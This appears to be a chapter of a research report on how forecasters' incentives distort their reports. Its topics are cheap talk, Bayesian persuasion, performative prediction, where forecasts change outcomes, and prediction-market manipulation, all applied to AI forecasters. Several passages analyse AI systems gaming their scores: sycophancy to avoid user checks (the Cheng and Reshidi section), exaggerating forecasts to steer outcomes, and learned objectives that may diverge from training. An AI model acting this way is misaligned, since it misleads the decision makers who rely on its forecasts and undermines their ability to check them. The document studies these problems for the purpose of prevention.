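### Allowing for a known bias

The mayor could instead leave the payment alone and read the forecasts sceptically. Suppose the mayor knows that B is 0.02 and raises the threshold for renting the hall from 40% to 50%, and the forecaster works this out. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 45%, it reports just over 50%, at a cost of 0.005, and the mayor correctly rents the hall. If it believes the chance is 35%, it would have to overstate it by 15 points to get the hall rented, at a cost of 0.045, so it reports 35% and the mayor correctly holds the ceremony in the park. The mayor makes the right decision whatever the forecaster believes, although some of the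 forecasts are still false.

This works only if the mayor is right about the forecaster. If the forecaster has no interest in the hall, its honest forecast of 45% now leads the mayor to hold the ceremony in the park, which is the worse place. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found in an experiment that suspicion of manipulation led managers to trust market prices less and choose worse policies, even when nobody had manipulated anything.

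When the decision is an amount rather than a choice between two options, the correction can be a simple subtraction. Suppose a city is deciding how much to spend on flood defences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its adviser knows the right amount but wants the city to spend 0.1 more. The adviser's loss is the square of the difference between actual spending and the amount it prefers, plus the square of the difference between the amount it reports and the right amount.

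If the city takes 0.1 off every report, the adviser's best response is to add exactly 0.1. Adding more would bring spending closer to what the adviser wants, but the extra penalty for misreporting would outweigh the gain. The city ends up spending the right amount, so the adviser incurs the penalty without any benefit. It can't do better by reporting honestly, because the city would take 0.1 off an honest report too.

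*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) shows that this pattern of inflating and discounting is quite general when misreporting is costly, but that it breaks down at the top of the scale. An adviser who sees a very great need has no room to inflate, so advisers with somewhat different information send the same high reports, and the city cannot tell them apart. Probability forecasts have the same problem, since nobody can report more than 100%.

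To correct for a forecaster's bias, decision-makers must also know its size. *Costly Misreporting and Earnings Management* (Jiang, 2023) describes a model by Fischer and Verrecchia in which a company's manager can inflate reported earnings, at a cost that rises with the square of the bias. The manager usually wants a high share price, but investors don't know how much the manager cares about it, and some managers may want a low one. Investors can therefore remove the bias only on average. If half of all managers add 10 to their reported earnings and the other half add nothing, investors who subtract 5 from every report will be wrong about each company by 5.

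An AI developer faces this problem if a system's bias varies by topic or user. The developer might be able to estimate the average bias from past results, but subtracting it from every forecast would make some of them worse.

### Advice that nobody can check

Subtraction worked for the city because misreporting had a downside for the adviser. Without that downside, if the city takes off 0.1, the adviser will add 0.2. If the city then takes off 0.2, the adviser will add 0.3, and so on without end, so knowing exactly what the adviser wants does not help the city recover the exact truth.

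Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and that nobody can verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a biased adviser can still convey some information through cheap talk, but in effect only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare has an example that fits the city. The right amount of spending is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the adviser wants the city to spend 0.1 more than the right amount. Suppose the adviser says "low" if the right amount is below 0.3 and "high" if above. The city then spends the middle of the range, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high".

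Suppose the right amount is exactly 0.3. The adviser would like the city to spend 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it is indifferent between saying "low" and saying "high". If the right amount is lower than 0.3, it prefers the result of saying "low", and if it is higher, the result of saying "high", so it has no reason to lie. A more precise message would not work, because the adviser could always gain by naming a slightly higher number.

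For a bias of b, the dividing line is at ½ − 2b. If b is 0.25 or more, there is no "low" range, and the adviser cannot convey anything. If b is 0.05, the adviser can credibly distinguish three ranges, with dividing lines at about 0.13 and 0.47. Even then, another equilibrium always exists in which the adviser's words carry no information and the city ignores them.

When nobody will ever check a forecast, a precise number from a biased source may give the decision maker no more information than "low" or "high" would. Real advisers may reveal more than the theory predicts. Kartik notes that people in experiments often reveal more than they would if lying had no downside for them, and that some seem to dislike lying for its own sake. Researchers have also had language models play cheap-talk games. It would be unsafe to assume that a trained system shares some people's dislike of lying.

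### Steering without a false report

A forecaster who cannot lie can still steer a decision by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must by law report the full results of the investigation, but chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question.

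The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict only the guilty 30% with a perfect one. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Anyone implicated is therefore 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts all 60, knowing that only 30 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

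The investigation in effect forecasts a 0% or a 50% chance of guilt. Both figures are correct on average, so a check of the prosecutor's record would find nothing wrong. An accuracy score would penalize the investigation, because it rewards forecasts for being informative as well as correct. Under the mayor's version of the quadratic score, a perfect investigation scores 0. The prosecutor's scores −0.5 in the 60% of cases where it gives a 50% chance, or −0.30 on average, but it raises the share of convictions by 30 percentage points. The prosecutor therefore gains only if a conviction is worth more than 1 point, which is half the range of the score.

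Any forecaster that chooses its own evidence can steer decisions this way, including an AI system that decides which searches to run before answering. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but a decision maker who sees only the final forecast knows less about how the forecaster chose its evidence.

### How checking changes the direction of the distortion

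In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) argue that when a user checks some of an AI system's answers, the pattern of checking can determine which way the answers lean instead of making them more honest. In their model, a company advertises how reliable its AI system is, but the system may be less reliable on the user's topic. The user judges its reliability from its answers and from any checks. The company chooses in advance how the system turns its estimates into answers, and it wants the system to look as reliable as advertised. The company doesn't gain directly when the system agrees with the user.

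A reliable system relies mostly on its evidence, so its answers are often far from what the user expected. A less reliable one should stay closer to the user's expectation, since its evidence is weaker. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples, a system as good as advertised would give its evidence 97% of the weight and the user's expectation 3%. The actual system should give its evidence only 30%, so to look more reliable than it is, it has to give answers further from the user's expectation than its evidence justifies.

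Suppose the user expects a house to sell for $500,000 and the system's own estimate is $510,000. If the user never checks, the company does best if the system multiplies the $10,000 difference by about 1.8 and answers $518,000. If the user checks a quarter of all answers at random, the best answer for the company is about $511,900. If the user checks every answer, the best answer is still about $510,600. Checking increases the penalty for exaggeration but never eliminates exaggeration, because a very small exaggeration carries almost no penalty even when a check exposes it. Shading a forecast near the mayor's threshold carries little penalty for the same reason.

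People may be more likely to check an answer that surprises them. A check tends to hurt a less reliable system even when it has answered honestly, because its estimates are further from the truth on average. If the chance of a check rises steeply enough with surprise, such a system does best by being sycophantic, moving some answers towards what the user already believes so that they are checked less often.

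Cheng and Reshidi calculated the best policy for the same system when more surprising answers are more likely to be checked. The chance of a check is zero for an answer that matches the user's expectation and rises towards a quarter for very surprising ones. Under this policy, the system shifts about 85% of its estimates towards the user's expectation and exaggerates the rest.

The foundation also checks forecasts unevenly, testing only those for projects it funds. A forecaster that wanted to avoid being tested would therefore have a reason to give low numbers, even if it did not care which project won.

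Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes honesty optimal in their model. The result assumes that the company cares only about looking as reliable as advertised and that users know how it has set up the system, which may not be true of a real product. Sycophancy also has simpler possible explanations, such as human raters preferring agreeable answers during training. Under the model, if avoiding checks is the cause, sycophancy should fade both on topics where the system is nearly as reliable as advertised and on topics where it knows almost nothing. Testing this prediction could help to tell the explanations apart.

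## What happens when a forecast changes the outcome it predicts?

In the examples of the last two sections, a forecast mattered because a decision maker used it to choose an option. A performative forecast changes the event itself, through people's reactions to the forecast. If r is the published forecast and f(r) is the probability of the event once people have seen it, then r is a fixed point when f(r) = r. A forecaster that knows how people will react can honestly report only a fixed point, because any other number would differ from the probability it would assign to the event after publication.

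In 1928, long before predictive AI, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the replies that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, gave in 1954. Both replies showed that a fixed point exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. If f is drawn as a curve across a square, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical one, its fixed points are where it meets the diagonal. The curve can't be below the diagonal at a forecast of 0% or above it at 100%, so it has to meet the diagonal somewhere.

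It may meet the diagonal more than once. For the newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run, Oesterheld and colleagues use the formula

f(r) = r − 1.5 × (r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

The newspaper can honestly publish 10%, 60% or 90%, because publishing any of these forecasts makes it right. The state of the bank therefore doesn't determine which one the newspaper should publish.

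When f jumps, as in the intensive-care example, it may have no fixed point. Suppose a radio station forecasts whether the road out of a stadium will jam. If the forecast is 50% or higher, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. If it is lower, they all take the road and it jams. Any forecast the station announces will therefore be wrong by about 50 percentage points or more. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an abstract case with the same structure.

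The station can still be right on average if it chooses its forecast at random. If it announces 50% on a random half of match days and 49.9% on the rest, the road jams on half of all match days, so forecasts of about 50% come true about half the time. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always find random forecasts that are calibrated in this sense, without knowing f and no matter how abruptly f jumps. The forecaster only has to publish forecasts and observe the outcomes, and four times as many observations roughly halve the remaining error.

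But calibration is a weak standard. Suppose an event always happens with the probability a forecaster publishes. A forecaster that announces 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events will happen. One that announces only 0% or 100% is also calibrated, and it is never wrong. Perdomo shows that a calibrated forecaster can even have the worst accuracy score of all available forecasters.

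### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues introduced two standards for predictions that affect what they predict. As before, S(r, q) is the expected score of a report r when the probability is q.

- A forecast r is performatively optimal if it maximises S(r, f(r)), the expected score when the forecast's own effects count.
- A forecast r* is performatively stable if no other report r has a higher S(r, f(r*)). It is the best report for the outcomes that r* itself brings about.

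When the probability of an event is held fixed, a strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected score only for reporting that probability. A stable forecast is therefore the same as a fixed point.

Perdomo and colleagues had in mind statistical models that make many predictions at once, such as a bank's model of which borrowers will default. If the model predicts a high risk, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then collects new data and retrains the model. The model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged.

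*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. The bank can check stability using only the loans it made with the current model, but to check optimality it would have to know how borrowers would have behaved under every other model. A stable model can still be bad, even though the data it produces will never contradict it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

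A model whose forecasts affect outcomes can perform well by learning (fitting the world as it is) or by steering (moving the world to a state that is easier to predict). A video platform, for example, can learn what its viewers like or push them towards tastes it can predict well. An optimal model uses whatever mix of the two scores best.

Whether optimality is desirable depends on what the model is for. Much of the machine-learning literature treats it as the goal. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that stable models can score far worse than optimal ones, and they develop methods for finding optimal models. Oesterheld and colleagues want forecasts people can rely on, so they treat the difference between an optimal forecast and a fixed point as dishonesty.

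### Why the best-scoring report is usually wrong

Suppose the foundation has already funded the battery project and now publishes a forecast of its success, and that a high forecast again attracts good engineers. Each extra 10 points in the forecast adds 2 points to the actual chance, and the only fixed point is 80%:

f(r) = 0.8 + 0.2 × (r − 0.8).

The number 0.2 is the forecast's influence. The forecaster receives the quadratic score in the version where a perfect forecast earns 1, which pays 1 − 2(1 − r)² if the project succeeds and 1 − 2r² if it fails. With q = f(r), its expected score is

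1 − 2(r − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

The first penalty is for inaccuracy, and the second is for how unpredictable the project is. A forecaster whose forecast affects the project can shrink the second penalty by pushing the project's chances away from 50%, which an ordinary forecaster can't do.

If the forecaster honestly reports 80%, it loses nothing for inaccuracy and its expected score is 0.68. If it reports 90%, the actual chance rises to 82%. It then loses 0.0128 for being off by 8 percentage points, but the penalty for unpredictability falls from 0.32 to 0.2952, so its expected score rises to 0.692, the highest any report can achieve.

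With more influence, the forecaster exaggerates more, until it reaches 100%:

| Influence | Best-scoring report | Actual chance after the report | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 83.8% | 80.4% | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 82% | 8 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 86% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 90% | 10 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 96% | 4 |

The error shrinks again in the last rows because a very influential forecast largely brings about the outcome it predicts. A small error is therefore no evidence that the forecast didn't affect the outcome. With an influence of 0.8, the report is only 4 points off, but it has raised the project's chance of success by 16 points.

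The foundation may welcome the extra engineers. But if the fixed point had been 20% instead of 80%, the best-scoring report would have been 10%, and the project's actual chance of success would have fallen to 18%. The forecaster overstates the chances of projects that will probably succeed and understates the chances of those that will probably fail, because doing so makes both more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues found the same pattern in an example with a biased coin. When the influence a is below one half, the optimal report is (1 − a)/(1 − 2a) times as far from 50% as the fixed point is, provided the result stays between 0% and 100%.

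Some forecasts make the outcome they predict less likely. For example, a hospital's forecast that a patient will soon be readmitted can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025, *When Predictions Shape Reality*). In such cases the influence is negative, and the forecaster's incentive reverses. With a fixed point of 80% and an influence of −0.2, the forecaster does best to report about 76%, because the lower figure raises the actual chance to about 81%.

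The problem is not specific to the quadratic score. Recall that G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecaster when the event has probability p. For any smooth proper scoring rule, the expected score of a report r is G(r) + G′(r)(f(r) − r), where G′ is the slope of G. As r changes, this expected score changes at the rate

G″(r)(f(r) − r) + G′(r)f′(r),

where G″ is the curvature of G and f′ is the influence. At a fixed point the first term is zero, because a very small misreport costs almost nothing. The second term is the gain from moving the event to where honest forecasters score better. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or G happens to be flat there. For a symmetric score, G is flat at 50%.

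Oesterheld and colleagues proved that these exceptions are rare. If f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family of functions, then with probability 1 no report strictly between the extremes is both optimal and a fixed point. They also showed that no strictly proper rule prevents the problem for every f. For any such rule, and any fixed point that gives every outcome some chance, there is an f for which the forecaster does better by reporting something else. This is true even when the influence is always below 1 and the fixed point is the only one.

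### How large the error can get

Setting the rate of change above to zero gives the size of the error. For two outcomes, an optimal report satisfies

|r − f(r)| ≤ |f′(r)| × |G′(r)| / G″(r).

The error is at most the forecast's influence on the event, multiplied by the steepness of the honest score and divided by that score's curvature. Steepness measures how much the forecaster gains by changing the event's probability, and curvature measures how much the forecaster loses by being wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this bound for any number of outcomes.

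The error can never exceed half the influence under the quadratic score, or about 22% of the influence under the logarithmic score. In the battery example, a forecaster paid by the logarithmic score would report about 85.5%, and the actual chance would then be about 81.1%. That error is roughly half as large as under the quadratic score.

A sponsor can also reduce the forecast's influence on the outcome. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who predicted only a short time ahead, so that new health measures would not have time to change case numbers much. A sponsor can also ask for conditional forecasts or ask about situations that the forecast cannot affect.

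With two outcomes, a sponsor who knows the forecast's greatest possible influence on the outcome can make the error as small as they like by using a scoring rule for which G grows exponentially, as Oesterheld and colleagues do. If G(p) = e^(kp), its slope divided by its curvature is 1/k everywhere, so the error is at most the influence divided by k. If the influence is at most 0.2, setting k to 20 keeps the error within 1 percentage point.

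Such a rule is hardly practical, because the penalty for a given misreport also grows exponentially with the probability. With k = 20, the penalty is about 22,000 times as large when the actual chance is 75% as when it is 25%. A human forecaster who would lose one cent at 25% would lose about $220 at 75%. Training an AI system on this score would do very little to improve its forecasts of less likely events. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with a similar guarantee has this defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the sponsor demands a smaller error.

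With three or more outcomes, there isn't even an impractical solution. For any given influence, there is some level of error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. A report on two outcomes can only move along a line, but the possible reports on three outcomes fill a triangle. G is like a landscape above that triangle, with contour lines along which an honest forecaster's score stays the same. A report can move sideways along a contour while people's reactions move the actual probabilities uphill, to where scores are higher. Making the landscape more curved in one direction does not remove this sideways route.

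The theorem rules out perfect guarantees, but the error it proves unavoidable is small. For weak influence, the proven minimum error is about 1.3% of the influence, where error is the straight-line distance between the reported and actual probabilities. The true minimum could be much larger, and we can learn little from the proof about how well a carefully chosen rule would do in practice.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes under the quadratic score. They generated 1,000 random linear versions of f and found the optimal report for 948, abandoning the other 52 because the calculations took more than two minutes. The average distance between the optimal report and the actual probabilities was 0.100. A forecaster makes an error of that size if, for example, it overstates one outcome's chance by 9 points and understates each of the others by about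 2. Half of the errors were below 0.076, and a quarter were above 0.138.

These figures are for highly influential forecasts. The line Oesterheld and colleagues fitted to their results implies an average influence of about 0.56, nearly three times that of the battery forecast. The fixed point's distance from giving every outcome an equal chance predicted the error somewhat better than influence did, as one would expect if the forecaster exaggerates whatever is already likely. We know f for few real forecasts, so nobody can say whether these random cases resemble those an AI forecaster would meet.

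### When several forecasts would be honest

Suppose the sponsor could make the forecaster report only fixed points. The newspaper's forecaster could still choose between 10%, 60% and 90%, and an accuracy score would still reward some of these choices more than others. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecaster expects 0.82 at 10%, 0.52 at 60% and 0.82 at 90%. It would never choose 60%, and it would be indifferent between 10%, which means a quiet week, and 90%, which means a probable panic.

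Oesterheld and colleagues show that this preference for extremes holds generally. Because G is bowl-shaped, a fixed point that lies between others never has the highest score under a strictly proper rule. With many outcomes, the forecaster tends to prefer the fixed points where the future is most predictable. Checking its accuracy would reveal nothing wrong.

If the forecaster in the bank example may also misreport, it can score slightly better by making a bank run likely, even though it has no interest in the bank. Its best report near the lower fixed point is about 3%, with an expected score of about 0.844. If it instead announces that a run is certain, the actual chance becomes 94.6% and its expected score rises to 0.892, the highest available. The logarithmic score does not prevent this. Its penalty for false certainty is unlimited, so the forecaster would announce about 97% instead of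 100%, but the actual chance of a run would still be about 94%.

Under the exponential rules, the forecaster favours the highest fixed point if G rises with the probability of a run, and the lowest if G falls. A newspaper that would rather not cause a run could use a rule with a falling G. But it would have to know in advance which outcome is better, and its forecaster would then have a strong incentive to bring that outcome about, even though the newspaper only wanted to avoid causing a run.

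### Learning without a reward for steering

The forecaster in these examples compares the scores that different reports would receive, taking into account each report's effect on the event. Many learning methods do not make that comparison. In repeated retraining, a developer publishes a forecast, observes what happens and then chooses the forecast that would have scored best on those outcomes. Because the outcomes have already occurred, the new forecast cannot score better by changing them.

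With a proper score, each round of retraining replaces r with f(r). If the foundation starts by forecasting 100% for battery projects, 84% of them succeed. It then forecasts 84%, and 80.8% succeed. Further rounds bring the forecast closer to 80%, where it matches the success rate and stops changing. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way for a wide class of models if the forecast's influence is small enough and the penalty for error is smooth and sufficiently curved. If any one of these conditions is not met, retraining may not converge, as with the stadium road, where the forecast would alternate between 0% and 100% forever.

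Trial and error gives a different result. Suppose a program forecasts 75% for some battery projects and 85% for others, then moves towards whichever forecast has the better average score. The 75% forecasts average 0.665 and the 85% forecasts average 0.689, so the program moves up. It would pass 80% and settle at 90%. The scoring rule is the same, but this program compares scores from outcomes that its different forecasts helped to cause.

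Whether an AI system learns to steer outcomes can depend on how developers train it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that ordinary gradient training, which adjusts a forecast using the outcome that followed it, pushes towards fixed points if it treats that outcome as unaffected by the forecast. Reinforcement learning pushes towards the optimal report if it estimates how the score depends on the forecast, including through the forecast's effect on the outcome. If a developer tries many training methods, each in its own live test, and keeps the one with the best total score, this selection also favours methods that steer, even if each update within a test ignores the forecast's effects.

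No-regret learning also leads to fixed points. Regret is how much higher the forecaster's score would have been if it had reported the actual probabilities. A no-regret learner's average regret falls to zero over time, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that this happens exactly when its average error falls to zero. All three of the bank's honest forecasts have an expected regret of zero, so a learner can't reduce its regret by switching between them. These results depend on holding the events fixed when calculating regret. If a developer instead compares the forecaster's score with what it could have received by causing different events, the same approach leads to optimal reports.

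These methods remove the reward for choosing a fixed point, but they do not ensure a good outcome. If the newspaper starts with a forecast just under 60% and retrains, its forecasts fall towards 10%, but if it starts just over 60%, they rise towards 90% and it unintentionally causes a panic. An honest forecast of 60% would not last, because any small error would move later forecasts further away from it. Someone who wants the lower figure has to know that there are several fixed points and choose a starting forecast below 60%.

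A system trained this way is also not guaranteed to keep ignoring the effects of its forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues note that it may learn another objective that happens to fit the training examples, and pursue that objective when it makes new forecasts.

### When people know that an AI has predicted them

An AI prediction's influence depends on how people respond to it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 people. Most of the studies were based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A always held $1, and box B held either $3 or nothing.

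The experimenters told some participants that an AI system had already predicted whether they would take only box B or both boxes. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and was otherwise empty. The contents could no longer change, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. But someone who believes the AI can predict them may reason that people who take only box B tend to find $3 in it. The experimenters didn't say how accurate the AI was, and there was actually no predictive algorithm.

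In the first study, 41% of participants in the AI group gave up the sure dollar, compared with 26% of those who were told that a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, the figures were 45% for an AI and 15.3% for a random generator. Chatting with a language model before choosing made no clear difference. Human predictors can have the same effect. When the experimenters described similar choices in everyday settings, such as a job search, participants gave up the sure gain in 26.7% of answers after a prediction by an AI, 36.6% after one by a human expert, and 10.6% when nobody had made a prediction.

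None of these participants knew the AI's prediction when they chose, so these results show the effect of being predicted, not of reading a forecast. The fourth study came closer to testing a forecast that people can learn from. Its 201 participants faced the same choice five times, and after each round they saw the prediction and their winnings. For about half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only box B, and for the others, that they would take both.

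The AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, though its predictions never changed. Almost all of the improvement came from the people it predicted would take both boxes. By the last round, about 69% of them took both boxes, compared with about half of the other group. In terms of f, the prediction changed the share of people taking both boxes by about 18 percentage points, close to the influence of 0.2 in the battery example. Someone who saw only the AI's accuracy might have concluded that it was getting better at predicting people.

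Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it could have happened without faith in the AI, because the prediction also determined the money in the box. Participants whom the AI always expected to take both boxes found box B empty every time, so they earned $1 by taking both and nothing by taking only box B. They could have learned to take both without thinking about the AI. The study had no group that faced the same payoffs without an AI, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

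Some evidence suggests that belief in the AI also played a part. In the last round, 30.6% of the people who had repeatedly found box B empty still took only that box, about twice the share in the random group of the second study. In the other group, taking both boxes would have paid $4 instead of $3 in every round, yet the share who took only box B hardly changed. The random group was in a different study, though, and its participants had chosen only once.

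The payoffs make the experiment a better model of some real uses of prediction. A lender charges a borrower more if it predicts default, and a platform shows a video more prominently if it predicts that people will be interested. These predictions change what people stand to gain or lose, so they can come true even if people never see them or don't believe them.

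## When do other forecasters correct one that shades?

A forecaster who works alone can understate a better project's chances without penalty, but competition can change this. Suppose the foundation runs a decision market, and the battery project has a 60% chance of success and desalination 40%. A trader who wants desalination funded pushes the battery price from 60 cents down to 39. If another trader moves it back to 60, the foundation funds the battery project and both trades are scored. With the logarithmic score multiplied by $100, the second trader expects to gain about $9 and the first to lose the same amount.

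A false price offers a profit to anyone who knows it is false and can afford to bet against it. Some real decisions depend on whether such people trade. Chen, Gao and colleagues mention in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* that GE Energy ran markets on new technology ideas in 2005 and 2006. Its employees traded, and the ideas with the highest average price over the last five days won research funding.

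### Why a manipulator can make prices more accurate

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, go further and argue that a manipulator can make a market more accurate. They adapt a model by Kyle (1985), in which an informed trader knows what a contract is worth and noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons. Price-setters see only the total of all orders, not who placed them, and set the price at their best estimate of the contract's value.

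Suppose a contract on the battery project starts at 50 cents, its true value is typically about 10 cents higher or lower, and noise traders typically buy or sell about 1,000 contracts in total. In Kyle's model, the price-setters then raise the price by 5 cents for every 1,000 contracts bought unexpectedly. An informed trader who knows that the contract is worth 60 cents buys 1,000. This raises the price to 55 cents on average, so the trader makes an average profit of $50. Buying more would reduce that profit because it would raise the price of every contract the trader buys.

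Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator with a target price, whose loss grows with the square of the distance between the target and the actual price. The other traders don't know the target, but they know how likely different targets are.

If everyone expects the manipulator to buy 3,000 contracts, the price-setters subtract 3,000 from the total before they infer anything from it. The average bias therefore has no effect on the price, just as the city in the flood-defence example could subtract its adviser's known exaggeration. If the manipulator stayed out of the market, the price-setters would take the missing 3,000 orders as bad news about the project and lower the price.

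Only the unpredictable part of the manipulator's order is left, and to the other traders it is more noise. Suppose it doubles the typical size of the noise to 2,000 contracts. The price-setters can now infer less from each order, so they move the price by only 2.5 cents per 1,000 contracts. The informed trader can buy 2,000 contracts before the price reaches 55 cents and makes $100 instead of $50. Because the informed trader also doubles its order, the price ends up exactly as accurate as before.

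The improvement comes from research. Suppose it costs $70 to find out what the contract is worth. Without the manipulator, nobody will spend $70 to make $50, so the price stays at 50 cents and is typically wrong by 10 cents. With the manipulator, the research pays for itself, and the typical error falls to about 7 cents.

The journalist Matt Yglesias objected that coal and oil companies would gladly lose money in a climate prediction market if that weakened support for clean energy laws. Hanson replied in a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, that such companies would make the market more accurate. He accepts that any given purchase raises the price if the other traders think the buyer may know something. But he claims that accuracy improves on average, across everything a manipulator might want and everything traders might know. This average is less comforting to someone making one important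 decision, because in the example a manipulator who buys 2,000 contracts more than anyone expected still moves the price by 5 cents that day.

### What the argument assumes

The informed trader must have enough money to double its order and be willing to take the larger risk. If it can still buy only 1,000 contracts when the noise doubles, the typical error rises from about 7 cents to about 9. This may well happen in a company's internal market, where employees bet small sums.

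The other traders must also expect manipulation. If the price-setters believe that the noise is still 1,000 contracts, they will move the price by 10 cents when a manipulator buys 2,000, twice as much as if they had allowed for manipulation.

The harm may not fall even when the average error does. A manipulator might push prices hardest for the few decisions where a mistake would do the most damage, making the market less accurate there even as it becomes more accurate on average. The improvement also doesn't appear in every model of this kind. *Reputation markets* studies prices that serve as ratings of someone's reputation, and finds that if people can pay for information, the errors do not depend on how uncertain they are about the manipulator's intent. The ratings get no better, although the manipulator still loses money to the other users.

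The most demanding assumption is that somebody else can find out the truth. An outsider can learn only so much about a battery project, and the person who knows the most about it may be the one seeking funding for it.

### When the manipulator has information that others need

Chen and colleagues study this case with two traders, Alice and Bob, who each trade once, Alice first. Each has some private information about the coming flu season. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention will use the final price to decide how much vaccine to buy. Alice sells vaccine, so she gains from a high price, and Bob knows this.

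In an example that fits their model, Alice is equally likely to have evidence of a severe season, which puts the chance of widespread flu at 60%, or of a mild one, which puts it at 30%. Bob's information is independent of hers. The market uses the logarithmic score multiplied by $100, and Alice earns an extra $1 for every percentage point in the final price.

If Bob took Alice's reports at face value, she would report 60% even when she had evidence of a mild season. The false report would cost her about $18 in the market, but it would raise the final price by 30 points on average, which is worth $30 to her. Bob therefore can't trust a report of 60%.

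Alice can earn Bob's trust by exaggerating. If her evidence points to a mild season, reporting 68% would cost her slightly more than the $30 she could gain from it, so she would never do it. If her evidence points to a severe season, the same report costs her only about $1.40, because 68% is much closer to what she believes. So when Bob sees a report of 68%, he can conclude that her evidence points to 60%. He then adds his own information and moves the price to the right level, earning the $1.40 that Alice gave up.

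Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because Alice reports different numbers when she has different evidence. Chen and colleagues compare it to Michael Spence's model of education, in which productive workers take degrees that less productive workers would not find worthwhile. The final price reflects everything both traders know, even though one of them made a false report earlier. A decision maker who looked at the market before Bob traded would see 68% and buy too much vaccine.

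This equilibrium always exists if the two traders' information is independent. If their information is related, Alice may gain far more from convincing Bob when her evidence points to a mild season than when it points to a severe one. Any report costly enough to deter her from bluffing could then be too costly even when it is honest, in which case some information is lost.

Information can also be lost even when a separating equilibrium is available. In another equilibrium of the same example, Alice reports 60% whenever she has evidence of a severe season, and also 63% of the time when she has evidence of a mild one. Bob therefore treats a report of 60% as if it meant about 48%, before adding his own information. With that discount, reporting 60% on mild evidence gains Alice exactly as much as it costs her. Chen and colleagues give several reasons to expect the separating equilibrium instead.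 One is that Alice often does better in it. Here she would rather pay $1.40 to convince Bob of a severe season than have him treat her 60% as about 48%.

All this assumes that Bob is certain Alice sells vaccine. In the 2011 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues show that if he is unsure, and her possible stake is large enough, no equilibrium reveals everything Alice knows. A trader with no stake and evidence of a severe season reports 60%, and a vaccine seller with evidence of a mild season can report the same.

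The theorem does not show how much information is lost. If there is only a 10% chance that Alice sells vaccine, Bob treats a report of 60% as about 57%, so an honest trader loses little. Manipulation this rare does little damage on average, but when a seller with evidence of a mild season bluffs, the price is about 27 points too high.

Uncertainty about motives is harmful here but useful in Hanson and Oprea's model, where it makes research more profitable for the other traders, and their research reveals the truth. Bob cannot research what Alice knows. He can only discount her report, so he loses real information whenever she is honest.

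### A rich trader among followers

Another threat is a trader with so much money that the others can't fully offset its bets. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market with 100 ordinary traders and one "whale". The ordinary traders received noisy but unbiased signals of the contract's true value in each of 100 rounds. The whale always valued the contract at 60 cents, although it was worth about 50. Smart and colleagues varied the whale's share of the market's money and ran 100 simulations for each share.

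The whale needed about 40% of the money to cause what they call meaningful error, which made it about 67 times as rich as the average trader. They also derived a simple formula for the size of the error. Each trader's order is proportional to its budget and to the gap between its valuation and the price, and the price settles where buying and selling balance. It is then an average of everyone's valuations, weighted by money, so

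price error = whale's share of the money × error in the whale's valuation.

A whale with 40% of the money and a valuation 10 cents too high raises the price by 4 cents. It needs that much money only because its bias is modest. By the same formula, a trader who wanted the price up at any cost, and behaved as if a 50-cent contract were worth $1, could cause the same error with 8% of the money.

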